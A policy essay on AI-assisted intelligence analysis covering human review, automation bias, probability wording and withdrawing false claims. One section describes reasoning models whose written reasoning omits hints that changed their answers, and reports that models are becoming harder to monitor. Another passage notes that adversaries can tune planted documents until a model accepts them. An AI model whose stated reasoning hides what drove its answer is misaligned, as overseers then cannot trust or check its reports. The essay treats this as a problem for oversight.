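Clearing a claim means letting someone act on it without a person checking it first. The case for allowing this is that people can't read most of the claims anyway. In the example with one checker, 50 of the 9,075 unflagged claims are false, or about one in 180, compared with one in 20 unread claims without the checker. Reviewers would have to check all 9,075 to find those 50, which is about 91 hours of work for each false claim. An agency wouldn't do that much work for a watch-list entry, but it should before a strike that could kill a family.

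However, the 50 missed claims may share a cause, and they may all concern the same port. An adversary who can buy the same commercial model can also rewrite a planted document until the model accepts it. Once a claim is labeled "checked", people are less likely to look at it again.

Those objections are strongest where a false claim does serious harm or would stay hidden, so an agency could divide the work like this:

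| Claim and use | What the checker may do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's reported positions and dates are consistent | Clear it by rule | Arithmetic settles it |
| A port record shows that a ship called there; add it to a watch list | Clear it, with random checks by people | One source settles it, and officials can undo the entry |
| The cylinders on the ship are the ones the buyer asked about; board the ship | Rank it for people | The claim connects several sources, and models may all make the same false connection |
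| A building is a command post; bomb it | Rank it; a person checks every one | People die if it is false, and nobody may find out |
| A government intends to attack | Rank it for people | No document settles it |

Agreement among models is especially misleading for claims like the last. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models interpreted why pupils had made mistakes in mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with the human experts' consensus interpretation, and their majority answer was no closer to that consensus than the best single model's answer.

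Ranking can also go wrong. If reviewers get through only the top half of the list, the checker has in effect cleared the bottom half. The software should rank claims by the harm they could do as well as by how doubtful they look, and put claims on which the checkers disagree near the top. The models' confidence alone is a poor guide. In a small exploratory test of 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

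Someone could object that these rules are too strict, since tired reviewers also make mistakes and a good checker may beat them on some kinds of claim. If an agency can show that the checker beats its reviewers on its own claims, it has a reason to let the checker clear more of them, starting with those whose errors would soon be noticed. For a strike, it would also have to show that the reviewers and the checker together do no better than the checker alone. None of these experiments used intelligence reports, so they can't show whether a checker would meet either condition.

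## Keep human review effective

When an AI checker ranks claims for people to review, a reviewer makes the decision and the system logs her approval. The log records only that someone pressed a button, not whether she looked for an error or could have stopped the action if she had found one.

### What an approval leaves open

Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, points out that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the steps leading to a strike. Holding commanders responsible establishes whom to blame after a mistake, but reviewers can catch the mistake beforehand only if they have time, evidence, skill and the authority to refuse.

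| What the reviewer lacks | What she does | How an office can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Reads the label and approves | Approvals take seconds |
| Evidence | Sees "launcher, 79%" but not the picture | Nobody opened the source |
| Skill | Looks at the picture but can't tell a crane from a launcher | A specialist finds errors that she passed |
| Authority | Doubts the claim but approves it to avoid trouble | Nobody ever refuses, or commanders overrule every refusal |

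Suppose 3% of an office's claims are false and one reviewer has approved 400 in a row. The chance that all 400 were true is 0.97⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 200,000. Unless she received an unusually reliable batch, she has approved false claims, probably about 12 of them.

New software can also remove chances to notice an error. In a video that Palantir posted in March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed how Maven passes a possible target to commanders in a single workflow. People used to move detections by hand across eight or nine systems. That was slow, but each transfer gave someone a reason to look at the detection again. An office that removes the transfers should decide who will take that second look.

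### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried review is *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article about the war in Gaza for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and reported that an Israeli military AI system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that the person was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said the military knew that about 10% of the system's marks were wrong.

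If both numbers are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking for a man's voice or name would remove the women among them, but a male civilian with the same nickname as a fighter would stay on the list. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. If each name took half an hour, 20 reviewers working six hours a day would need 154 working days.

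The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides contradict each other on what the system does, but both could be right about the time spent, because officers can break a rule that requires an independent examination. Records of how long each officer had a file open, and what he looked at, would help settle the question of time.

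### Autonomy is only part of the question

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Witnesses told the members that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, raised the problem of the approval button.

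Joe Chapa, who studies applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argued that the debate should not focus "solely" on autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person. People took part at every stage before the strike on the school in Minab, and the result was still a disaster. Autonomy matters because it determines whether anyone has a chance to refuse, but it is a poor guide to whether that person has any basis for refusing.

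The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire with different levels of human involvement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares how the two services used them. The Army's training and procedures encouraged Patriot crews to trust the automation, while the Navy gave its crews a more active part in deciding what Aegis should do.

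During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Tornado was returning to its base when the Patriot system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had only about a minute to decide, and the Army had taught them to expect the computer to be right.

The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, so they would have done better to trust the display.

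This comparison has an advantage over laboratory experiments because it concerns trained crews in combat. But it rests on a handful of incidents, and the crews worked in different conditions. A Patriot battery on land may have hundreds of friendly aircraft overhead, while a ship at sea usually has fewer. The accidents show that training and procedure can produce over-reliance, but not how much of the difference between the services came from training.

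### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, causes two kinds of error. A reviewer may approve a false alert or overlook a real danger because the machine didn't flag it. Most experiments measure the first kind.

The largest study on a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

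A short introductory course might therefore make staff trust AI more. This is a guess, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. Their participants were also members of the public who had no experience at a radar console and faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how the public and participants from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, used AI advice in identification tasks. When the task was easy and the advice wrong, the odds of following it were about 61% lower for the West Point group than for the public, with a 95% range of 19% to 81%. If 30% of the public had followed the bad advice, for example, about 14% of the West Point group would have. People's beliefs about AI made no measurable difference.

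This is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show whether military training made the difference or whether the academy attracts and selects people who are harder to mislead. The result also covers only easy tasks. A targeting officer examining blurred images at three in the morning has far more reason to think that the machine has detected something she missed.

The effort required to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from approving a strike, and the participants weren't intelligence officers. Still, an office can easily make approval and refusal take similar effort.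 If approval takes one click and refusal takes a form with six boxes, the office can use the same form for both.

In another experiment in the same report, people wrote texts with a chatbot's help. The chatbot shifted the opinions in the texts towards its suggestions, and also shifted the writers' own opinions. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to draft her reasons for approving a claim may come to believe them.

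### Whether training and experience help

The evidence on automation bias is mixed, partly because researchers have tested such different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to judge things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The few studies that gave experts tasks like their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four that found none had also used experts on suitable tasks.

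That suggests people check more carefully when they know the work and care about the result. A count of 13 studies can't show how much more carefully, and a study may also find no bias because it had too few participants to detect it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research, much of it on pilots and control rooms, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Qazi and colleagues found a similar problem with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave six medical cases to 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received ChatGPT's normal advice scored about 85%, while those who received advice with deliberate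 errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. Because all the doctors had taken the training, the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

Experience with the task probably reduces the problem but may not remove it. An analyst who has read shipping manifests for ten years has her own idea of what "40 steel cylinders" might be, which a course on how neural networks work wouldn't give her.

Ellison (2026) supports such courses in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, arguing that analysts don't need to build AI tools but must be able to answer three sets of questions about them: what a tool is designed to find out, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents. A score may describe a pattern, for example, but not its cause. Ellison also warns that people examine an output less carefully when it confirms what they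 expected. These are sensible questions for a course, but the essay doesn't report a trial of one. A service could run a trial by giving the course to half its reviewers and planting the same errors in the material they all check.

### How AI shapes the problem before anyone judges it

All these experiments begin when a person sees an answer and has to accept or reject it. By then the AI system may already have narrowed the question. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot what the 40 cylinders could be, and it suggests centrifuge parts, rocket casings and pressure vessels for a chemical plant. If she picks one of the three and the cylinders are actually oxygen bottles, she will be wrong however carefully she compared the options.

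In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the National Intelligence University, argues that earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data, faster, and left the reasoning to them. Generative AI suggests hypotheses, summarises the evidence and drafts the story that connects it. It therefore influences how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider, and it can do so at every round of the work. She describes analysts changing from people who interpret the evidence into arbiters of the machine's interpretation.

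*Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes the same effect in military command. A commander keeps the formal authority to decide, but algorithms increasingly determine what information he sees. If intelligence is a kind of delegation, as Martin describes it, then a leader whose intelligence service passes part of the sense-making to a model has delegated to something he didn't choose. The analyst who answers to him may not know what the model left out.

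Pfaff also worries about junior analysts, who develop judgement by arguing through a draft with a mentor, because a chatbot can take the mentor's place. She treats loss of skill as an open question and offers no measurements of it. In medicine, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares the performance of 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their hospitals introduced AI that spots growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the AI, the share of examinations in which they found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so this doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. An intelligence office could look for the same pattern by having each reviewer do a few cases a month without AI.

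Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms add to the problem because they reward speed and easy reading, which gradually makes it harder for analysts to maintain deep understanding and restraint. These pressures rarely cause an immediate error that would warn anyone.

Pfaff makes five recommendations:

- Label which parts of a product came from AI, and describe the prompts behind them.
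- Require dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis, so that human thinking stays central.
- Use several AI models together with human judgement.
- Teach analysts about hallucination, bias and overconfidence in AI systems.
- Keep audit logs and carry out reviews when an AI-derived judgement turns out to be wrong.

The first and the last are the most useful, because a later reviewer can see how the analyst phrased the question and try a different phrasing. The third may help less than Pfaff hopes, because leading models often make the same mistakes. All five also depend on someone reading what they produce, such as a label saying that AI drafted two paragraphs.

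Pfaff is less convincing on what AI can't do. She supports the view that language models can't create new knowledge by noting that a model will give this answer when asked. A model's description of itself is poor evidence, and the mathematical results OpenAI published in October are hard to reconcile with that view. Her main argument doesn't depend on this point, because a system can influence how people frame a problem whether or not it thinks.

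### Six steps for the people who review

An office can arrange the work so that careless approvals are harder to give and easier to detect, since telling people to be careful doesn't remove automation bias.

1. Cap the load. If a proper check takes half an hour, no reviewer gets more than 12 claims a day. The rest go out marked "unreviewed" or don't go out at all. Without a cap, a busy day simply means less time per claim, and the log looks the same as on a quiet day.
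2. Have reviewers form a view before they see the AI's. The software shows the picture or the manifest with a neutral question, such as "What is this?", and the reviewer writes an answer and how sure she is. Only then does the system's answer appear.
3. Show the evidence against the claim. Someone other than the claim's author, or a separate program, searches for it, and the screen gives it the same space as the evidence in favour. In the cylinder example, this is where the customs form about oxygen bottles should turn up.
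4. Record reasons. The reviewer names the item that decided the matter and says what would change her mind. "Consistent with reporting" doesn't count. She writes as much for an approval as for a refusal.
5. Protect refusals. A refusal stops the action until a named senior officer overrules it in writing, and that officer can't be the one who proposed the action. Nobody's promotion depends on how many claims she lets through.
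6. Plant known errors among the real claims and count how many the reviewers catch.

The second step also shows how the AI affects reviewers' judgement. Suppose reviewers get 75 of 100 test claims right before they see the AI's answers. Afterwards they correct ten wrong answers but change six right answers to wrong ones, which leaves them with 79 right. The AI has helped overall, but it has also led them into six mistakes. If all six concern buildings, the office should stop showing reviewers the AI's answers about buildings until they have committed to their own.

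This step works less well when the claim is the only reason for the review. A reviewer who receives the file on a single Chinese cargo ship will guess that somebody suspects it. Mixing in files on ordinary ships helps, but reviewing each one takes time.

The fifth step lets a reviewer block an urgent strike until a senior officer reads her reasons and signs. An officer could object to giving a nervous reviewer that power, but the delay might have made commanders look at the warnings they reportedly set aside before the Minab strike.

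### What 35 planted errors out of 50 show

Airports test their X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. A review office can similarly test its reviewers by planting false claims. Suppose it plants two a day for 25 working days, and reviewers catch 35 of the 50. They caught 70%, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 56% to 81%.

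The office with 2,000 claims a day reviews 240 of them, of which about seven are false. If its reviewers catch 70% of false claims, they miss about two of the seven each day. Across the range of catch rates, they miss one to three.

Fifty planted errors are also too few to show whether a new procedure works. If reviewers catch 42 of the next 50, the rate has risen from 70% to 84%, but luck could easily explain the difference. The same rise with 200 planted errors in each period would be convincing. The test is also unsuitable for grading individuals, because with 20 reviewers, each sees only two or three planted errors. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors will miss both of two errors 9% of the time. If all 20 reviewers were that good and saw two errors each, about two of them would miss both by chance.

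Planted errors have to resemble the ones that do damage. If a tester plants reports of ships moving at impossible speeds, reviewers may catch them all and still miss a false connection between two accurate documents. The tester can reuse past mistakes with the names changed. The tester should also plant some true claims that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Planted claims should be rare. If every fifth claim is a test, reviewers will be more alert than on a normal day, and the results will overstate how many errors they usually catch.

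When a reviewer misses a false claim planted as a test, it becomes a false report with official approval. The software should withdraw it before release, a second person should check every day that this has happened, and no copy should enter a database that AI systems search. For strike lists, the test is safe only on a separate copy that can't reach a pilot.

### What the steps cost in time

The times below are assumptions, and an office should replace them with its own.

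| Step | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Cap the load | None, but more claims stay unread |
| Form a view first | 8 minutes per claim |
| Read the contrary evidence | 5 minutes per claim |
| Record reasons | 3 minutes per claim |
| Have a senior officer read refusals | 1 minute per claim (20 minutes for one claim in 20) |
| Plant two errors a day | 2 hours 14 minutes a day for the whole office, including writing them |

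A check that took 30 minutes now takes 47, so the 20 reviewers review about 150 claims a day instead of 240. Their coverage falls from 12% of the output to 7.5%.

If the office picks claims at random, the steps aren't worth the time they take. Suppose they raise the share of errors that reviewers catch from 70% to 90%. Reviewers would then find about four false claims a day, down from five, because they would check far fewer claims.

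The extra steps prevent more harm overall when the office reserves them for the most dangerous claims. Suppose 100 of the day's claims could each do 1,000 units of harm if false, and only those get the full procedure. On average three of them are false, so catching 90% instead of 70% prevents another 600 units of harm. The reviewers still have time for 79 ordinary checks of less dangerous claims, down from 140. If each of those claims could do 100 units of harm, the 61 lost checks would have prevented about 128 units. The extra steps would still prevent more harm than the lost checks even if they raised the catch rate on the dangerous claims by only five percentage points.

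## Report the claim with its uncertainty, and withdraw it if it proves false

A claim that has passed review still has to reach a commander or minister, who may have two minutes to read it. If "possibly centrifuge parts" becomes "centrifuge parts" on the way, the leader may make the same mistake as if nobody had checked the claim.

### Score, probability and confidence

A report about the 40 cylinders could contain three different kinds of percentage, and a hurried reader may take them for the same thing.

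The *score* is the number that software shows beside a claim. In many image classifiers, a formula scales the model's raw results so that they add up to 100% across all the model's labels. If an image shows an army crane and the model has no label for one, the formula divides the 100% among wrong labels, and "missile launcher" may get 83%. When an analyst asks a chatbot how sure it is, the chatbot generates "94%" one fragment at a time, like the rest of its text. An office can't treat either number as a probability until it has measured the system's calibration.

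The *probability* is the analyst's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, given all the evidence. *Confidence* describes how solid the basis for that estimate is. Suppose two analysts, Anna and Ben, each estimate a 60% chance that a ship is smuggling. Anna relies on 100 past inspections of the company's ships, 60 of which found contraband. Ben relies on five inspections of another company's ships, three of which found contraband. If the next five inspections of each company find nothing, Anna's estimate falls to 57% and Ben's to 30%.

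A commander who has to act at once should treat both estimates as 60%. If he has a day to spare, he should spend it gathering evidence about Ben's ship, because new evidence is much more likely to change his decision there.

Reports can also mix different kinds of statement. Kent's classic CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a briefing officer who reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The officer adds that it is almost certainly a military airfield, and that the other country could lengthen the runway and possibly will. A photograph shows the runway, but the airfield's purpose is a judgement, and the extension depends on a decision that the other government may not have made yet. A data-fusion system might print "military airfield" and the runway's length in the same row, without marking which is a judgement and which is a measurement.

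### The seven levels of probability in Directive 203

Directive 203, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), prescribes the words for probability that American analysts must use. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives two terms for each level:

| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
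| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Someone who reads "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high confidence" and "attack". The analyst should write that an attack is unlikely and explain in a separate sentence how good the evidence is.

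These terms are still rather vague. "Likely" covers claims that are false anywhere from 20 to 45 times in 100. The directive requires the terms but doesn't forbid adding a number, so an analyst who has one should give it.

Combining these terms can also mislead readers. Suppose the cylinders are "likely" to be centrifuge parts and, if they are, "likely" to be for Iran. The chance that both are true is between 30% and 64%, so the whole claim could be unlikely. A summary that calls both "likely" hides this. A language model may also write "likely" only because the word is common in intelligence reports. The analyst then has to choose a range herself or delete the word.

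Many analysts apparently ignore the scale. One who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used it, because it is cumbersome and much of the best work happens in emails and phone calls. The writer then calls analysts "quite unlikely" to use the scale and explains that this means less than 30% of the time. Readers could not have inferred that figure from the phrase alone, which is a good argument for having a scale.

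Nobody has settled how to apply the scale to AI. One of the open questions that The Cipher Brief connects with Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, is how much confidence should accompany a machine's findings. Researchers are building systems that state their own uncertainty, according to *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, but it is unclear how analysts will use those figures.

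### How senior British officials reacted to AI-derived intelligence

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the best public study of the people who read these reports. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned it from CETaS, the security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a simulated threat to an election. The officials received assessments based on the invented output of a plausible AI classifier.

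The officials scrutinised AI-derived intelligence much more than they usually would. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They considered its output a good reason to investigate, but not enough on its own for high-stakes action. They wanted other sources to confirm it, preferably ones a person could interpret. Officials with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and one official without such knowledge admitted, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

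The British officials were cautious because they knew AI was involved. In the ship case, officers received an AI-derived claim in the format of a standard report and began preparing to board. Labeling the claim as AI-derived might have made them as suspicious as the British officials.

Hughes and colleagues would not label every use of AI. Mentioning a marginal use could overload readers, and details about a tool could lead them to give it too much weight. Most people they spoke to thought that a final report usually needs to state only that AI played a part, since the analyst remains responsible for assessing its errors. Pfaff would label which parts came from AI. A reasonable rule is that the first paragraph should explain what the AI contributed if the main judgement depends on the AI's output being correct.

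The study also proposes simplifying technical measurements for decision-makers. Analysts would reduce a model's error rates and other test results to two measures, its accuracy and its past consistency, then combine them into one "statistical confidence" rating to help them word the final judgement. A single rating suits a busy minister, but it can hide the base rate, so analysts would have to work out the rating separately for each use.

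Hughes and colleagues make six recommendations:

- The body that sets British analytic standards should write guidance on AI-related uncertainty, with standard terms and a threshold for mentioning AI.
- Reports should stay readable for everyone, with technical details available on request.
- The intelligence assessment academy should find out what training analysts need, and help provide it.
- Decision-makers and their staff should get basic briefings on AI and how the government tests it.
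- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI-derived intelligence.
- The government should accredit AI systems for intelligence work, while each organisation tests them for its own specific problems.

The briefings would suit a cabinet meeting but not an air-defence crew, and the study deliberately left out tactical decisions. It also used only one scenario, with 16 people who knew researchers were watching them. Officials may well ask for less reassurance as AI becomes familiar, as Hughes and colleagues expect, but familiarity doesn't make a system more accurate. An agency should relax its checks only when the system's measured results improve.

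### Turn a confident sentence into a usable report

Suppose a chatbot produces this sentence about the invented ship:

*The vessel is carrying 40 centrifuge components for Iran's nuclear weapons program (confidence: 94%).*

After tracing the sources and obtaining a photograph, an analyst could send the commander this instead:

> A Chinese cargo ship in the Gulf of Oman is carrying 40 steel cylinders, and we don't know what they are. They are unlikely (about 40%) to be centrifuge parts, and about as likely to be sections of steel pipe. We have low confidence in these estimates because they start from a rough guess about what ships on this route carry. The ship's manifest of 2 April lists the cylinders. A patrol aircraft photographed them at 06:40 today, 23 April, and the picture shows no valves, so gas bottles are very unlikely (about 17%). In a call on 12 April, an Iranian buyer asked about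 "the cylinders" but named neither a ship nor a purpose. The idea that they are centrifuge parts first came from a language model, which connected the manifest, the call and a public article. None of the three identifies the cargo. An analyst read all three in the original languages, and a second analyst examined the photograph without seeing the model's answer. Nobody has inspected the cylinders. Padded cases would point to centrifuge parts, and loose stacking on deck would point to pipe. An aircraft can photograph the packing by 18:00, and the ship will stay in the area until tomorrow.

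To reach these estimates, the analyst started with chances of 10% for centrifuge parts, 80% for gas bottles and 10% for pipe, then adjusted them for the missing valves. A 40% chance is "unlikely" under Directive 203, but a commander who read only that word might ignore a serious chance of nuclear smuggling. If he also has the number, he can see why another photograph is worth having.

The last paragraph matters most to the decision-maker. A commander might send a boarding party after reading "94%", but has a good reason to keep watching the ship after reading "40%" and learning that a better answer will arrive by 18:00, while the ship is still within reach.

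Where there isn't room for six paragraphs, such as on a watch officer's screen, the same report could read "40 steel cylinders, contents unknown; centrifuge parts about 40%; evidence weak; new photograph due 18:00". A link could open the longer version, with the technical details below it, as in the layered reports that Hughes and colleagues recommend. The analyst should write the short version, because a program that shortens the report might drop "contents unknown".

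### When a result passes every check but nobody can explain it

A machine-checked proof can be correct even if no mathematician understands it. If such a proof showed that an enemy could break one of a defence ministry's codes, the ministry should replace the code without waiting for someone to explain the proof. Explaining it might take years, and replacing a sound code by mistake would only waste money. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked.

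Most unexplained results in intelligence depend on a track record rather than a proof. Suppose a system predicts which ships will switch off their radio broadcasts within a day, and 180 of its last 200 predictions came true, but nobody knows what it responds to. A coastguard can still use it to decide where to send a patrol aircraft, because a wasted flight does little harm and each mistake shows up the next day.

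The same record wouldn't justify sinking one of the ships. It shows that about one prediction in ten is wrong, but not which ones. A switched-off radio also isn't evidence that a ship is carrying weapons. The commander needs evidence about the particular ship before taking an irreversible action.

A track record can also mislead if conditions change. A system might find hidden launchers in archived satellite pictures with great accuracy by relying on how sharp each picture is, because analysts ordered sharper pictures of places they already suspected. It would pass a test on pictures from the same archive, but it might find nothing on a new border where all the pictures are equally sharp. Someone who understood how the system worked could have predicted this failure.

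Understanding matters even more when a leader wants to change what will happen. A model might use a neighbour's orders of blood for its field hospitals to predict attacks correctly, but blocking the blood wouldn't prevent an attack. To prevent one, the leader has to know why the neighbour wants to attack. So the British officials had some reason to trust AI more with predicting events than with explaining their causes.

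An explanation does not by itself make a result reliable. People can invent a plausible reason for a coincidence, so an explanation needs its own test. For the launcher detector, an engineer could blur the sharp pictures and see whether the accuracy collapses.

Directive 203 allows analysts to base their confidence partly on their understanding of the topic. They can therefore give an unexplained result a high probability but have only moderate confidence in it. The coastguard's analyst might write, "The ship is very likely to switch off its radio tonight. The system was right in 180 of 200 similar cases, but we don't know what it responds to, so our confidence is moderate."

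### Why a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence

An analyst who can't explain a result may ask the model to explain it, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The Cipher Brief's proposal to replace the intelligence cycle warns that these accounts don't faithfully record why a model reached its conclusion. The model computes each word with billions of numerical operations, and the written reasoning may leave out whatever most influenced the answer.

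Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic study. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but newer ones aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

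The written reasoning is still useful because it can reveal real problems, such as a plan to cheat or an invented source, although finding none proves little. Reviewers can also check the claim in each step. If a step cites the manifest for the cylinders' diameter of 15 centimetres, a reviewer can look up the figure there.

Changing the input is a better way to find out what influenced a model's answer than asking the model. Suppose the model's explanation cites the manifest. The analyst can run the question ten times with the manifest and ten times without it. If the answer is "centrifuge parts" nine times with it and eight times without it, the manifest probably made little difference. She can also replace "Chinese ship" with "Norwegian ship" in a copy of the documents. If the answer then changes to gas bottles, the ship's flag influenced the original answer, whatever explanation came with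 it.

### Withdraw a claim that proves false

Correcting the original report isn't enough, because other people may have copied it, acted on it or put it in a database. An office can withdraw a claim in six steps.

1. Put a hold on the claim as soon as someone has a serious reason to doubt it. The label "under review" should appear wherever the claim does. Anyone about to take an irreversible action gets a phone call immediately.
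2. Find every product and decision that used the claim. This takes minutes if the office gave the claim a number and recorded each use at the time, but could take weeks if someone has to search old emails.
3. Tell the users what was wrong, what is still true and what they should do now. For the ship, the notice could read, "No source identifies the cylinders. The ship's position and departure date are correct. Do not board on the basis of our earlier report." The office should ask each user to confirm that they have read it.
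4. Remove the claim from every collection that AI systems search, including summaries, saved conversations and copies that allies hold. If anyone used it to train or test a model, they should remove it from that data too and retest the model, because deleting a document doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Investigators need one copy in a locked archive.
5. Look for other claims with the same cause, such as those from the same model version, faulty translation or outdated list.
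6. Reopen the decisions. Somebody has to take the ship off the watch list, and tell its owner if the mistake caused any damage.

The notice in the third step doesn't repeat the false claim. If it read "the report that the ship carried centrifuge parts was false", a search for ships with centrifuge parts might retrieve the notice, and a careless summary could omit "was false".

The record of uses matters because warnings get lost between offices. Suppose five of the offices that received a report each drew on it to write their own report for 20 further readers, and every warning reaches 90% of the people it should. If the original office relies on those five to pass on a warning, about 81 of the 100 further readers will hear of the mistake. If it can use the record to contact them directly, about 90 will, and it can then phone those who haven't confirmed.

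The fifth step may uncover a larger problem than the original mistake. Suppose the chatbot misidentified the cylinders by connecting unrelated documents, and the same version made 600 other claims that month by connecting documents. The office checks 60 at random and finds nine false ones. That suggests about 90 false claims among the 600, though the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 155. The office's 20 reviewers could check the remaining 540 in a little over two days. They should start with the claims that someone is about to act on.

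Directive 203 requires analysts to explain changed judgements, which helps readers of the next report, but it has no procedure for recalling the earlier one. An analyst whose agency won't correct an error can complain to the analytic ombuds at the director of national intelligence's office, normally after trying the agency's own procedures. The ombuds keeps complaints confidential, with exceptions such as serious misconduct, which may help an analyst who is afraid to contradict a superior.

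### Keep the work behind the report

The same essay in The Cipher Brief proposes keeping the whole analytic record, not only the finished document. Analysts would record how reliable they considered each source, how much weight they gave it, and which alternatives they rejected. The system would store each judgement as structured data that nobody could revise afterwards. Once the outcome is known, the office could score the judgements and trace a mistake to the source or assumption that caused it.

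This would make a recall much easier. If an office learned that a source had lied, it could find every judgement that depended on him and see how much each would change without him. Readers could also query the record instead of waiting for the next report.

The essay claims only that the record would let an agency measure accuracy and diagnose errors, not that it would make analysts more accurate by itself. Its writers, who build intelligence programs, acknowledge that they have yet to prove the approach over a long period.

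Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. Keeping 20 passages of 300 words for each of 2,000 claims a day would take about 72 megabytes, roughly as much as a minute of phone video. The analysts' time would cost far more. They might also write cautiously if they knew their discarded ideas would stay on file for years, and a spy who stole the record would learn about the agency's sources as well as its conclusions. People don't always know why they reached a judgement either, so a human record is only partly better than a model's account of itself, though it does identify someone an investigator can question.

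American agencies already have some duty to keep AI records. The National Archives has told them to keep records of the AI usage and results that they rely on in decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The article reports that two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to the White House to ask how it retains chatbot inputs and outputs. They cited the school strike, the ship case, and public reports that Trump had asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would respond to Maduro's capture. They requested a closed briefing by 11 November.

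### Who investigates when a false claim causes harm

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported on 22 September that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations of the Minab strike and the ship case. They wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* says they want inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, to have unrestricted access. They also want the watchdogs to look for other serious AI targeting failures that the public hasn't heard about, and to publish more of their findings.

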